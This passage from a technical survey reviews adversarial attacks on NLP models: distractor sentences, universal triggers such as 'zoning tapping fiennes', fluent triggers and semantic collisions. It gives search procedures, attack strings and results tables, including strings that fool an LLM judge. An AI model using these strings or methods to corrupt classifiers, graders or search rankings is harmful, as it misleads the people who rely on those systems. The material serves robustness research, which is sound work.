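| Added text | No search | Chosen against another model | Up to 5 tries on the tested model | Thousands of tries on the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
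| Fluent sentence | 43.4 | 36.1 | 31.3 | – |
| Word string, question words allowed | – | 51.0 | – | 6.7 |
| Word string, common words only | – | – | – | 46.1 |

The main comparison, 31.3 with 6.7, changes both the type of text and the amount of search. Two of the missing results would be particularly useful: fluent sentences with AddAny's search budget, and word strings with no search. The first would require a program that can write thousands of valid sentences for each question, whereas AddSent relied on paid workers for every sentence.

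Ten random common words, chosen without a search, lowered the models' scores on the film questions by at most 0.2 points. Relevant words did much more damage. Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, joined each question to its wrong answers, shuffled all the words and added the result to the end of the passage. They reshuffled whenever a wrong answer survived intact. They never queried the model to choose a string, yet the accuracy of the large version of BERT fell by about half on average over seven test sets. On MCScript, which has questions about everyday activities, it fell from 87.7% to 36.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. The strings contained both question words and wrong-answer words, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

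Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested something similar on SQuAD itself. They copied the sentence that contained the answer, deleted the answer from it and added the rest to the end of the paragraph. This fragment is usually ungrammatical and keeps most of the words that link the original sentence to the question. Adding it lowered four newer models' F1 scores by 5 to 14 points. That is far less than AddAny's 69-point drop, although newer models may be harder to distract and the fragment keeps its original word order.

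### AddAny against BERT

BERT's results show the effect of search more clearly, because it did much better than the older models against misleading sentences but no better against strings found by a search against it. In *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*, Nizar and Kobren (2020) repeated the AddAny experiment on the smaller version of BERT. Its F1 fell from 89.9% to 5.9%, about as low as the older models' scores. AddSent lowered it to 53.2%, so the gap between the two attacks was 47 points instead of 25.

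One of their examples resembles the strings that misled BiDAF. The question was "What theatre was the best example of 'Polish monumental theatre'", and the added string was "theatre best monumental example was example theatre example land main". BERT answered "land main", the only two words in the string that are not in the question.

Liu and colleagues used ready-made AddAny strings instead of running a new search against each model. They do not specify which models the strings came from. The F1 scores were:

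| Model | No attack | Ready-made AddAny | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| QANet | 83.3 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| BERT, smaller version | 88.4 | 47.8 | 49.9 |
| BERT, larger version | 90.6 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | 92.5 | 68.2 | 64.8 |

Without a new search, the two attacks are about equally damaging. The smaller BERT scored 47.8% on ready-made strings and 5.9% on strings from Nizar and Kobren's search against it. Each group trained its own copy of BERT, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a 42-point difference is too large to be explained by that.

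Nizar and Kobren also studied an attacker who can see BERT's answers but not its probabilities. They queried BERT with made-up questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and trained a second BERT on its answers. This copy reached 83.6% F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions. They ran AddAny on the copy and tested the resulting strings on the original. The copy's F1 fell to 9.7%, but the original scored 68.3%, so the strings were a much weaker attack than AddSent.

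They attributed AddAny's poor transfer to its stopping rule, which ends the search as soon as the copy's most probable answer is wrong, even if the correct answer is a close second. A slightly different model may still prefer the correct answer. Their revised attack continues until none of the copy's *k* most probable answers shares a word with the correct answer. This reduced the original model's score to 42.4%, compared with 53.2% under AddSent. When the attack used a second copy, trained on paragraphs of random words, the original model scored 76.1% under the old rule and 52.2% under the new one. The revised strings are just as ungrammatical as the old ones, so their grammar can't explain why AddAny transferred poorly.

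This experiment's version of AddSent left out the workers' corrections, so some of its sentences were probably ungrammatical. Liu and colleagues used the corrected sentences and got a similar score for the smaller BERT, 49.9% compared with 53.2% here. Human editing does not seem to have weakened AddSent much. It may even have helped the attack, because five workers editing the same sentence give the program several versions to try.

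### The effect of word order alone

None of these comparisons changes only the order of the words, but another experiment by Si and colleagues comes close. They left the passage and the correct answer unchanged and added a randomly chosen sentence from the passage to each wrong answer. In one version they kept the words in order, and in the other they shuffled the whole lengthened answer.

On average, the ordered version did more damage, reducing BERT's accuracy by 50.3% of its original value, compared with 37.3% for the shuffled version. The results varied widely between test sets. On MC160, a small set of questions about fictional stories, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 17.5% with ordered text and to 46.5% with shuffled text. On MCScript, shuffled text did more damage, lowering accuracy to 29.9%, compared with 38.6% for ordered text. Ordered text did more damage on four of the seven sets and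 shuffled text on three, though the difference was less than two percentage points on two sets.

Shuffling also scrambled the original wrong answer, which may have made it easier to reject, and a longer answer option differs from text at the end of a paragraph. But if broken word order were damaging in itself, the shuffled version should have done more harm fairly consistently, and it did not.

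## Short nonsense phrases that mislead a model on any input

AddAny ran a new search for every question, and its strings lost most of their effect on other models. A *trigger* is one fixed word sequence that misleads a model when an attacker adds it to any input of a given kind. The attacker searches only once, and anyone can then use the trigger without access to the model. But a trigger can't contain the rare words of a particular question, and those words gave AddAny much of its effect.

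In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues described a way to find triggers and tested it on film reviews, sentence pairs and SQuAD. The search uses gradients, so it needs full access to at least one model.

### How the search works

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label positive reviews as negative. Write *t* for the trigger, *x* for a review, *ỹ* for the label the attacker wants and *f* for the model. The loss *L* is −log of the probability that the model gives to *ỹ*. If that probability is 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and if it is 0.9, the loss is 0.1. The search looks for the trigger with the lowest average loss over a dataset *D*:

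*t*\* = argmin over *t* of (1/|*D*|) Σ *L*(*ỹ*, *f*(*t* + *x*))

Because of the average, a word that flips one review and does nothing to the others gets a poor score.

Running the model on every word in the vocabulary, at every position, would be slow. Wallace and colleagues instead estimate the effect of each swap, building on an earlier method called HotFlip. Write *e* for a word's vector and *g* for the gradient, which here indicates how the average loss over a batch of reviews changes with the vector at one position of the trigger. For a small step, the loss changes roughly in a straight line, so

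estimated change in loss = (*e*(new word) − *e*(old word)) · *g*

The search starts from "the the the" in front of every review in the batch. Here is one update, with made-up vectors of two numbers instead of the usual hundreds. Let "the" be (0.1, 0.2) and let the gradient at the first position be (−1.0, 0.5). The estimates for three possible replacements are:

- "zoning", at (0.9, −0.3): 0.8 × −1.0 + (−0.5) × 0.5 = −1.05
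- "film", at (0.3, 0.5): 0.2 × −1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.05
- "delightful", at (−0.6, 0.4): (−0.7) × −1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.80

"Zoning" has the lowest estimate, but the estimate may be far off because swapping a whole word is a large step. So the program takes the 20 words with the lowest estimates, runs the model on the batch with each of them, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. If that word is "zoning", the trigger becomes "zoning the the". The program then moves on to the second position. It repeats the process with new batches until the trigger stops changing.

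Producing the estimates for the whole vocabulary takes less computation than running the model once. Like AddAny, the search does not reward grammar, so the result is usually nonsense.

Keeping only the best word at each position can miss a pair of words that work well together. For SQuAD, the program therefore uses *beam search*, which keeps the five best versions of the trigger at each position and extends all of them. This improved the SQuAD triggers substantially but made little or no difference for classifiers.

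### Reviews, sentence pairs and questions

The reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences about films. Wallace and colleagues excluded words on a standard list of sentiment words, since putting "awful" in front of a positive review would prove little. Against a recurrent network, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes". With those three words in front, the model's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, the trigger was "comedy comedy blutarsky", and accuracy fell from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers reduced accuracy more. On positive reviews, accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

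They also attacked a model that uses ELMo, a system that computes a word's vector from its letters and context. Here they searched over characters. The four-character string "u^{b" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

The second task was natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The data came from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). The attack put a single word in front of the hypothesis. For pairs labelled as entailment, "nobody" reduced the accuracy of the ESIM model from 89.5% to 0.03%. The Decomposable Attention model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 0.15%, and it labelled 99.4% of these pairs as contradictions. For pairs labelled as contradiction, the best triggers lowered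 accuracy by only about 8 to 18 points on average.

For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues chose a wrong answer for each type of question, then searched for words to put around it. The target for "where" questions was "new york", and the search against BiDAF produced "; : ' where new york may area where they". With this string in front of the paragraph, BiDAF answered exactly "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions. The strings for other question types produced their target answers for 48.3% of "who" questions, 44.0% of "when" questions and 31.6% of "why" questions.

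These success rates aren't comparable with AddAny's F1 scores, because AddAny succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a trigger succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer.

The words around "new york" in the trigger matter more than "new york" itself. Putting only "new york" in front of the paragraph succeeded on 16.9% of "where" questions, while the full trigger with "los angeles" in place of "new york" succeeded on 49.2%.

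### Words that give away the label

A model that learns to treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction has picked up a real pattern in the SNLI dataset. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trace the pattern to how the dataset was written. Crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The easiest way to write a false one is to negate the caption. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of a worker who turns "A boy in a large pool" into "Nobody is in a pool".

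Another easy way to write a contradiction is to say that the people in the photo are asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) found three words for sleeping among the ten that best predict a contradiction. "Cat" is also a strong predictor, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns *annotation artifacts*. To measure how much these patterns reveal about the label, they trained a simple classifier that sees only the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, although without the premise it should do no better than guessing. Always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%.

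They ranked individual words by *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label equals log [ P(label | word) / P(label) ]. The 2025 paper reports that the phrase "nobody is" occurs in SNLI only in contradictions, so P(label | word) is 1. The three labels are about equally common, so P(label) is about 1/3 and the PMI is about log 3, or 1.1, the highest value possible. Gururangan and colleagues add 100 to each count so that a word seen only twice can't rank first by chance.

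Wallace and colleagues computed the same ranking and found "nobody" first among words linked to contradiction. "Sleeping" and "cats", two more of their triggers, were in the top 0.01%. They then took high-ranking words directly from the data and found that adding "no", "tv" or "naked" to entailment hypotheses reduced the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy to between 1.5% and 3.8%. On SNLI, an attacker with a copy of the training data could therefore do nearly as much damage with word counts as with a search.

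An attacker can recover the same associations from the model without the data. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) started from strings of "the" and changed the words until a model was as confident as possible in a given label. It then searched for triggers using these texts in place of real examples. When it generated hypotheses without premises, one of the triggers it found was "zebras", which reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 0.5%.

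Artifacts also help explain why contradictions were harder to attack. SNLI models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. A trigger is the same for every pair, so it can't repeat the words of each premise. Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is why their triggers rarely pushed a model towards entailment.

The dataset still contains the artifacts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trained another model on hypotheses alone, and its main signs of contradiction were again "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

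### Question types and word order in SQuAD

Word statistics explain less on SQuAD. Wallace and colleagues counted which words tend to appear within four words of the answer for each type of question. "Because" ranks first before the answers to "why" questions, and it is in their "why" trigger, but that trigger also contains "how", which never appears near those answers. They also built triggers by picking words at random from the ten highest-ranking for each question type. The best of 20 such "where" triggers succeeded on 19.9% of questions, barely more than "new york" alone.

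In another test, the researchers cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", and applied the triggers again. BiDAF now gave the target answer to every "who", "when" and "where" question and to 96.0% of "why" questions. In the full questions, the other words had sometimes led the model to the right answer despite the trigger.

The 100% shows a strong preference for "new york" but isn't an error rate, because "where?" on its own has no single correct answer. Many of these paragraphs must name other places that would fit the question equally well. The model likely chooses "new york" because of the repeated "where" beside it.

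Wallace and colleagues also shuffled the words around the target answer ten times and tried each trigger at the end of the paragraph. For these tests they used triggers built against two copies of BiDAF together. The "where" trigger in this set was "; into where : new york where people where where". The figures are success rates on BiDAF, in percent:

| Question | Original trigger | Target answer alone | Shuffled, average | Shuffled, best of ten | At the end |
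|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 37.4 |
| Who | 34.4 | 13.8 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 13.5 |
| When | 39.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 13.9 |
| Where | 42.9 | 16.9 | 34.8 | 40.8 | 31.6 |

Success after shuffling was clearly low only for the "why" trigger, though they describe the average as low. The "who" and "where" triggers kept about four fifths of their success. In the "where" trigger, half of the eight words around "new york" are "where", so many shuffles change little. In the "why" trigger, all the added words come before the answer and end in "because :", and most shuffles move "because" away from the answer.

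The "when" trigger gives the best evidence that order matters. Shuffled versions were, on average, less effective than the date alone, so the other words slightly protected the model when they were in the wrong order. Yet the best shuffle worked almost as well as the original. BiDAF is therefore sensitive to the order of these words, but the orders that work are not grammatical.

Position also had a large effect. The search had optimised all the triggers for the beginning of the paragraph. Moving them to the end, where Jia and Liang put their distractors, made the "why" trigger more successful but cut the success of the "who" and "when" triggers by more than half.

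### Triggers on other models

Wallace and colleagues tested the SQuAD triggers on three models they had not used in the search. One was QANet, which has a different design from BiDAF. The other two were versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo and one that also processes words character by character.

| Question | Built against | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
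| Why | one or two copies (same trigger) | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | one copy | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| Who | two copies | 34.4 | 28.9 | 7.3 | 33.5 |
| When | one copy | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| When | two copies | 39.4 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 18.4 |
| Where | one copy | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| Where | two copies | 42.9 | 14.4 | 30.7 | 8.4 |

Averaged over the four question types, triggers built against one copy succeeded on 43% of questions on BiDAF and 18% on the other three models. The target answers alone would have succeeded on about 8% of questions on those three. Building the trigger against two copies helped with "who" and "where" questions but made no real difference for "when" questions. Similarly, AddAny's strings transferred better when the target was an ensemble.

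Some of the trigger's words help only against the original model, BiDAF. Removing any word lowered the success rate on BiDAF, but a shortened version, "where new york where where where", succeeded on 51.3% of questions with the ELMo model, up from 30.7% for the full trigger. The higher figure is not a pure measure of transfer, because Wallace and colleagues queried the ELMo model to decide which words to remove.

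The SNLI triggers worked about as well on a model that the search never used. The search used ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model, and the five best triggers for entailment pairs lowered their accuracy by about 89 points on average. The same triggers lowered the accuracy of a Decomposable Attention model with ELMo by 90 points. All three models learned from the same dataset, so they probably picked up the same artifacts.

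### When the trigger changes the right answer

All these figures assume that the trigger leaves the correct answer unchanged, which is doubtful for "nobody". One SNLI hypothesis reads "There are at least three people on a loading dock". If "nobody" is added to the front, a reader might ignore it as a typing error or might take the sentence as a denial. If the sentence is a denial, the model is right to answer "contradiction". Wallace and colleagues report no human labels for the altered pairs.

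Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, found the same problem in fact checking. Their model, based on BERT's successor RoBERTa, classifies a piece of evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or being insufficient to judge it. They ran the trigger search for each of the six possible changes from one label to another and listed the three best single words for each. Of these 18 triggers, 8 were negation words such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither".

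They then added a second objective to the search. Another model rated how similar the claim's meaning was before and after the trigger, and the search had to keep that rating high while misleading the fact checker. These are the fact checker's F1 scores, averaged over the ten best triggers for each change of label. (F1 here measures how well the model assigns labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has nothing to do with overlapping words.)

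| Claims | No trigger | Ordinary search | Search that also preserves meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | .866 | .602 | .763 |
| Supported, pushed towards "refuted" | .938 | .060 | .702 |

About 60% of the overall damage disappeared. Any extra requirement leaves the search with fewer words to choose from, so this doesn't mean that 60% of the original attacks were invalid. The similarity model was also imperfect, since "never" remained the best trigger for turning "supported" into "refuted" and still reduced F1 to .048. Still, the largest drop in the ordinary search came from this change of label, which a negation word can really cause.

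The objection also applies to triggers other than negation words. Two other SNLI triggers, "sad" and "championship", made the Decomposable Attention model label most entailment pairs as neutral. If a reader takes "sad A woman is walking" to mean that the woman is sad, the hypothesis includes a detail that the premise neither confirms nor rules out, so neutral is the correct label.

In sentiment analysis, the ban on sentiment words is supposed to prevent this. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) mainly aimed to make triggers read more naturally, but in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* they also ran the original search on SST and got "sucks lifeless lifeless". It lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%, but a review that opens with those words is arguably no longer positive. "Bad bad bad", which needs no search, lowered accuracy to 37.8%. Singla and colleagues reported similar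 damage with "useless endurance useless", although they say they removed sentiment words too. "Zoning tapping fiennes" did less damage than either of these searched triggers, but it is much better evidence of a model mistake, because none of its words indicates whether a film is good.

This objection applies least to the SQuAD triggers, because a jumble that contains "new york" and several copies of "where" doesn't change where the events in the paragraph took place.

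Newer models can also fail on fixed strings. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge (2025)* reports that GPT-4o, when grading answers, accepted responses containing only punctuation, such as a colon, as correct in up to 35% of cases. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, looked for triggers against Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a document with probabilities instead of text. Without gradients, they made random edits to a short string of words and kept the versions that most changed the average answer on ten documents. They banned words that name the subject of the question, so that the string would not change the correct answer. One string per dataset reversed the model's answer on 43% of documents that had not been used to find the string, while a neutral note reversed none. A string found with a question about computer science papers also worked on 90% to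 100% of the documents in five other datasets, whose questions concerned other subjects, such as sports news and chemistry patents.

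## How much damage is lost when the added text must be fluent

An attack that must read like English has fewer words available at each position than AddAny or the original trigger search, so it will probably do less damage. Measuring how much less requires two attacks on the same model and task that differ only in how fluent the text must be. AddSent and AddAny differ in many other ways, but several later experiments come closer to isolating the effect of fluency.

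### Changing single words or the whole sentence

*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack with two versions, one of which controls the language more tightly. Both use an autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns a sentence into vectors and a decoder network turns the vectors back into a sentence. This autoencoder follows the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, whereas most work from left to right. In "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989", the verb "ended" is the root, and "Trump" and "series" depend on it. The encoder works upwards from the bottom of the tree, so the vector at the root summarises the whole sentence. The decoder starts at the root and works downwards, choosing each word based on the word above it and the grammatical relation between them.

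To attack a SQuAD question, the program turns the question into a statement with a fake answer. "Who ended the series in 1989?" becomes "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989". The program encodes this statement as a vector *z* and uses gradients to look for a small change *z*\* that minimises

‖*z*\*‖ + *c* × *f*(*z* + *z*\*)

Here *f* measures how far the model's score for the fake answer falls short of its best score for any other answer, and *c* sets how much *f* matters compared with keeping the change small. In this example, the decoder then produced the new sentence "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and the model answered "Donald Trump".

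The sentence version of T3 changes only the root vector, which summarizes the whole sentence, and the decoder then builds a new sentence from it. The word version changes the vectors of individual words, so it can replace one word with a more damaging one even if the new word doesn't fit the sentence. For example, it turned "I had an emergency situation" into "I had an appalled situation". Both versions reuse the tree of the starting sentence, so even the word version keeps some grammatical structure.

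The scores below are for exact match, not F1:

| Added text | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| T3, sentence version | 49.1 | 29.3 |
| AddSent | 46.8 | 25.3 |
| T3, word version | 29.3 | 15.0 |

The sentence version did 62% as much damage as the word version to BERT and 68% as much to BiDAF. The difference was smaller when Wang and colleagues tested the same texts on a second copy of BERT, which scored 32.3% with the word version and 47.0% with the sentence version. With the text at the front of the paragraph, the scores were 31.9% and 42.4%.

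Fluency doesn't account for the whole difference. AddSent, which doesn't use gradients, did slightly more damage than T3's sentence version, so fluent sentences can do more damage than the ones T3 found. Wang and colleagues also replaced the tree autoencoder with an ordinary left-to-right one, which has no grammatical constraint. It did much less damage than either tree version, leaving BiDAF at 51.3%, so looser grammar didn't help in that case. The word version's advantage probably comes from being able to adjust each word separately.

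In the human ratings, 28 crowdworkers compared 600 pairs of texts and preferred the sentence version's language in 69.5% of the question-answering pairs. But the sentence version's text can still be ungrammatical. It produced "Donald Trump networks regain a rating leads on american on 1985", while the word version produced "Teachers on their group group Donald Trump". The experiment therefore compares bad English with somewhat worse English, and neither is as broken as AddAny's strings.

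People scored about the same on both versions, with an F1 of 81.8% on the sentence version and 82.9% on the word version, compared with 91.0% on the original paragraphs. Most of their wrong answers did not come from the fake answer. When their answers tied, Wang and colleagues picked one at random. Resolving ties in favour of the correct answer raised the word version's score to 89.2%, though a fair comparison would apply the same rule to the original paragraphs.

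On restaurant and shop reviews, where a model predicts one to five stars, the gap between the two versions of the attack depended heavily on the model. BERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 0.7% under the word version and to 36.3% under the sentence version. The accuracy of a smaller self-attention model fell from 70.4% to 3.3% under the word version and to 19.0% under the sentence version.

### Triggers that read like phrases

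Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, looked for triggers that could pass for English. The original search by Wallace and colleagues replaces one word at a time, while the new one searches over the input to a text generator called ARAE, which produces the words. ARAE converts a vector of random numbers into the vector of a possible sentence, then decodes that into words. During ARAE's training, a second network was trained to distinguish the generated sentence vectors from those of real sentences, which pushed the generator towards text that resembles its training data.

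Almost any random vector therefore gives something like a phrase. The search starts from a random vector *n*₀, puts the resulting phrase in front of a set of inputs, and moves the vector in the direction that increases the classifier's loss *L*:

*n*(next) = Π[ *n* + η∇*L* ], with ‖*n* − *n*₀‖ ≤ 10

η is the step size. Π pulls the vector back whenever it has moved more than a distance of 10 from its starting point. With a larger limit the search can reach more phrases, but the generator receives vectors unlike those it was trained on and its output becomes unnatural. With a smaller limit the attack is weak. Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 starting points. From the results they chose the trigger with the best balance between low classifier accuracy and low loss under GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. This loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

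They compared their triggers with those of the original search, on the same classifiers and at the same lengths. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent:

| Inputs | No trigger | Natural, 3 words | Original, 3 words | Natural, 8 words | Original, 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive | 89.0 | 43.0 | 18.9 | 26.95 | 15.51 |
| SST, negative | 82.6 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 8.55 | 2.85 |
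| SNLI, entailment | 89.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79.8 | 54.6 | 47.2 | 26.8 | 23.0 |

On film reviews, eight-word natural triggers did 84% as much damage as those from the original search when the reviews were positive, and 93% as much when they were negative. The natural triggers were "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" and "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents". Those from the original search were "collapses soggy timeout energy energy freshness intellect genitals" and "sunny vitality blessed lifetime lifetime counterparts without pitfalls". The gap was larger with three-word triggers, especially on positive reviews, where "but neither the" did 66% as much damage as "drown soggy timeout".

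Part of this difference may come from leftover sentiment words rather than grammar. Song and colleagues banned a standard list of sentiment words, but the three-word trigger that the original search found for negative reviews was "vividly riveting soar", which sounds like praise. The natural trigger was "combined energy efficiency", which is unrelated to film. If leftover sentiment words helped the original search, the table overstates how much damage is lost by requiring fluency.

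On SNLI the bias is in the opposite direction and overstates the damage from fluent triggers. A fluent phrase is more likely than a jumble to make a claim, and a claim can change the correct label. For example, one natural trigger for entailment pairs was "he was jailed". A reader might well take it as part of the hypothesis, which would then no longer follow from a caption about a man walking a dog. "There is no", a natural trigger for neutral pairs, has the same problem as "nobody". Some of the near-total success on these pairs is therefore not model error, so the near-tie between the two kinds of trigger is weaker evidence than it looks.

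The best-matched test in the paper uses no gradients. Song and colleagues took 256 random phrases from the ARAE text generator and 256 random strings of words, and kept the most damaging of each, so both kinds of text had the same number of tries. Averaged over the three lengths, including five words, accuracy on positive reviews was 49% with the best phrase and 46% with the best word string. On contradiction pairs, it was 52% with phrases and 55% with word strings, so the phrases did slightly more damage. Only negative reviews showed a large gap, with 50% for phrases and 26% for word strings. Random draws from a vocabulary contain many rare, vivid words, while the generator mostly produces common ones, and a rare word of praise may be what makes the model classify a negative review as positive.

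Choosing for fluency among finished candidates barely reduced the damage. The eight-word triggers chosen with the GPT-2 criterion lowered accuracy to 26.95% and 8.55%, compared with 26.84% and 7.68% for those chosen without it. The triggers chosen without it had a GPT-2 loss about two units higher, or roughly seven to nine times the perplexity. Among the 256 candidates for negative reviews, the correlation between accuracy and GPT-2 loss was −0.08. It would be strongly negative if the most damaging triggers were the least fluent. However, all the candidates came from the same generator, so little can be inferred from these results about nonsense triggers.

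People noticed the improvement in fluency. When shown one trigger of each kind, they judged the natural one more natural 77.8% of the time and the original one 10.9% of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time. With the triggers attached to real inputs, the figures were 61.2% and 21.7%. But when people judged one text at a time, they called only 44.3% of the inputs with natural triggers natural, compared with 22.8% for the original triggers and 83.1% for unaltered text. The loss of damage measured here is therefore for triggers that close about a third of the gap in naturalness between the original triggers and unaltered text.

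Word frequency separates nonsense from ordinary text better than grammar does. The words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur on average 14 times in the SST training data, while words in ordinary reviews average 6,700. Song and colleagues report that their own triggers are much closer to ordinary text on this measure. Grammar checkers hardly separated the two kinds of trigger. On the SST triggers, Scribens found 12.5 errors per 100 words in the natural triggers and 15.6 in the originals, while Chegg Writing found 21.9 and 28.1. Each set of six SST triggers contains 32 words, so the Scribens rates probably represent four errors and five. On the SNLI triggers, the rates were 2.1 and 4.2 with Scribens, and 8.3 and 20.8 with Chegg Writing. A rule-based checker finds few errors in a string such as "energy energy freshness intellect" because the string has too little structure to break grammatical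 rules.

### A newer attempt with a grammar filter

Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the original word-by-word search and added two constraints. They allowed only three-word triggers that match common patterns of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also changed the search to maximise the classifier's loss minus a penalty for perplexity under GPT-2. Their best trigger for positive SST reviews, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", reduced accuracy to 4%, compared with 8.6% for "sucks lifeless lifeless" from the unconstrained search. On negative reviews the constrained search did slightly less damage, reducing accuracy to 12.1% compared with 9.3%.

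The first result is poor evidence that requiring fluency increases the damage. The experiment did not exclude sentiment words, so the trigger probably succeeds because it is an insult, and its grammar may contribute nothing.

An unconstrained search can choose any trigger that a constrained search can, so when the constrained search finds a better one, the unconstrained search must have stopped before finding the best trigger. In another pair of runs, which started from random candidates and used the part-of-speech filter, adding the perplexity penalty lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 22.7% to 9.0%. Differences of this size between runs are larger than the effect being measured. The paper also reports no human ratings or perplexities for the finished triggers, and it tests them on the same development set as its other comparisons. It does show that three words can easily satisfy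 a part-of-speech pattern.

### Fluent text that resembles something else

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) made the same comparison on four tasks and found that requiring fluency reduced the damage by very different amounts. The attack searches for text that is unrelated to a given target text but that a model rates as similar in meaning. For example, an attacker could insert such text into an irrelevant article so that a search engine that scores documents by similarity ranks it highly. The researchers banned words from the target text, along with hundreds of others that the model rated as closely related to it, so the attack could not succeed by repeating them.

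Their unconstrained attack maximises the model's similarity score *S*. The "natural" version builds the text from left to right and maximises

(1 − β) × *S* + β × log P

where P is the probability that a language model gives to the text, and β sets the importance of fluency. Both use gradients and have full access to the model. An intermediate version also aims for a high probability, but it fills part of the text with very common words. These are the success rates in percent:

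| Task | What counts as success | Unconstrained | Low perplexity only | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, news (MRPC) | Similarity above 0.5 | 97.8 | 81.0 | 98.6 |
| Paraphrases, Quora questions | Similarity above 0.5 | 97.3 | 91.1 | 88.8 |
| Choosing a reply in a chat | Ranked first of 20 | 99.8 | 92.9 | 86.0 |
| Document search | In the top 10 | 49.9 | 20.6 | 12.3 |
| Summarising a news article | Ranked first | 99.4 | 90.7 | 30.4 |

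(The chat figures are for one of two models. The other gave nearly the same results.)

Requiring fluent text lowers the attack's success rate by anywhere from nothing on MRPC to about 70 points on summarising. Some of that range comes from how each task defines success. On MRPC, fluency lowered the average similarity from 0.93 for the unconstrained texts to 0.78 for the natural ones, but both are well above 0.5. In summarising, the added text has to score higher than every sentence of the article. The unconstrained texts averaged 0.69 and the natural ones 0.37, while the sentences that belong in the summary scored 0.51.

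In document search, the target was a short query on a narrow topic. Song, Rush and Shmatikov suggest that the fluent version of the attack is weaker here because few fluent texts can match such a query without using its words.

The middle column shows why perplexity alone is a poor test of fluency. Language models give low perplexity to repeated common words, so the intermediate version produced text that ends in "to to to to to". This text is even less fluent than the unconstrained text but has much lower perplexity. On summarising, it kept 90.7% success, three times as much as the natural version. An attacker may therefore lose very little success if the text only has to meet a perplexity threshold, but a great deal if it has to be readable. Even the natural texts are not very good English. One of them, a reply to someone who had trained as a vet, begins "then not have been an animal, or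 a human or a soldier".

Fluency did not improve transfer here, although it seemed to in the comparison of AddSent with AddAny. On MRPC, 64.5% of the unconstrained texts still worked on a second copy of BERT trained from a different random start, but only 41.4% of the natural ones did. Neither kind worked on RoBERTa. AddSent therefore probably transfers well because it imitates the question, which misleads many models, rather than because it is fluent.

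### Replacing words in the original text

For in-place edits the cost of fluency is hard to separate from the cost of preserving meaning, because a careless replacement can damage both. The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, introduced by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It works in these steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the model's probability for the correct label falls. The words that cause the largest falls are the most important.
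2. Take the most important word and list up to 50 words with similar vectors.
3. Drop candidates with a different part of speech, and those that make the sentence encoder's vector for the whole text too different from the original.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the model's label, use the one that best preserves the meaning of the text, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that most reduces the probability of the correct label, and move to the next word.

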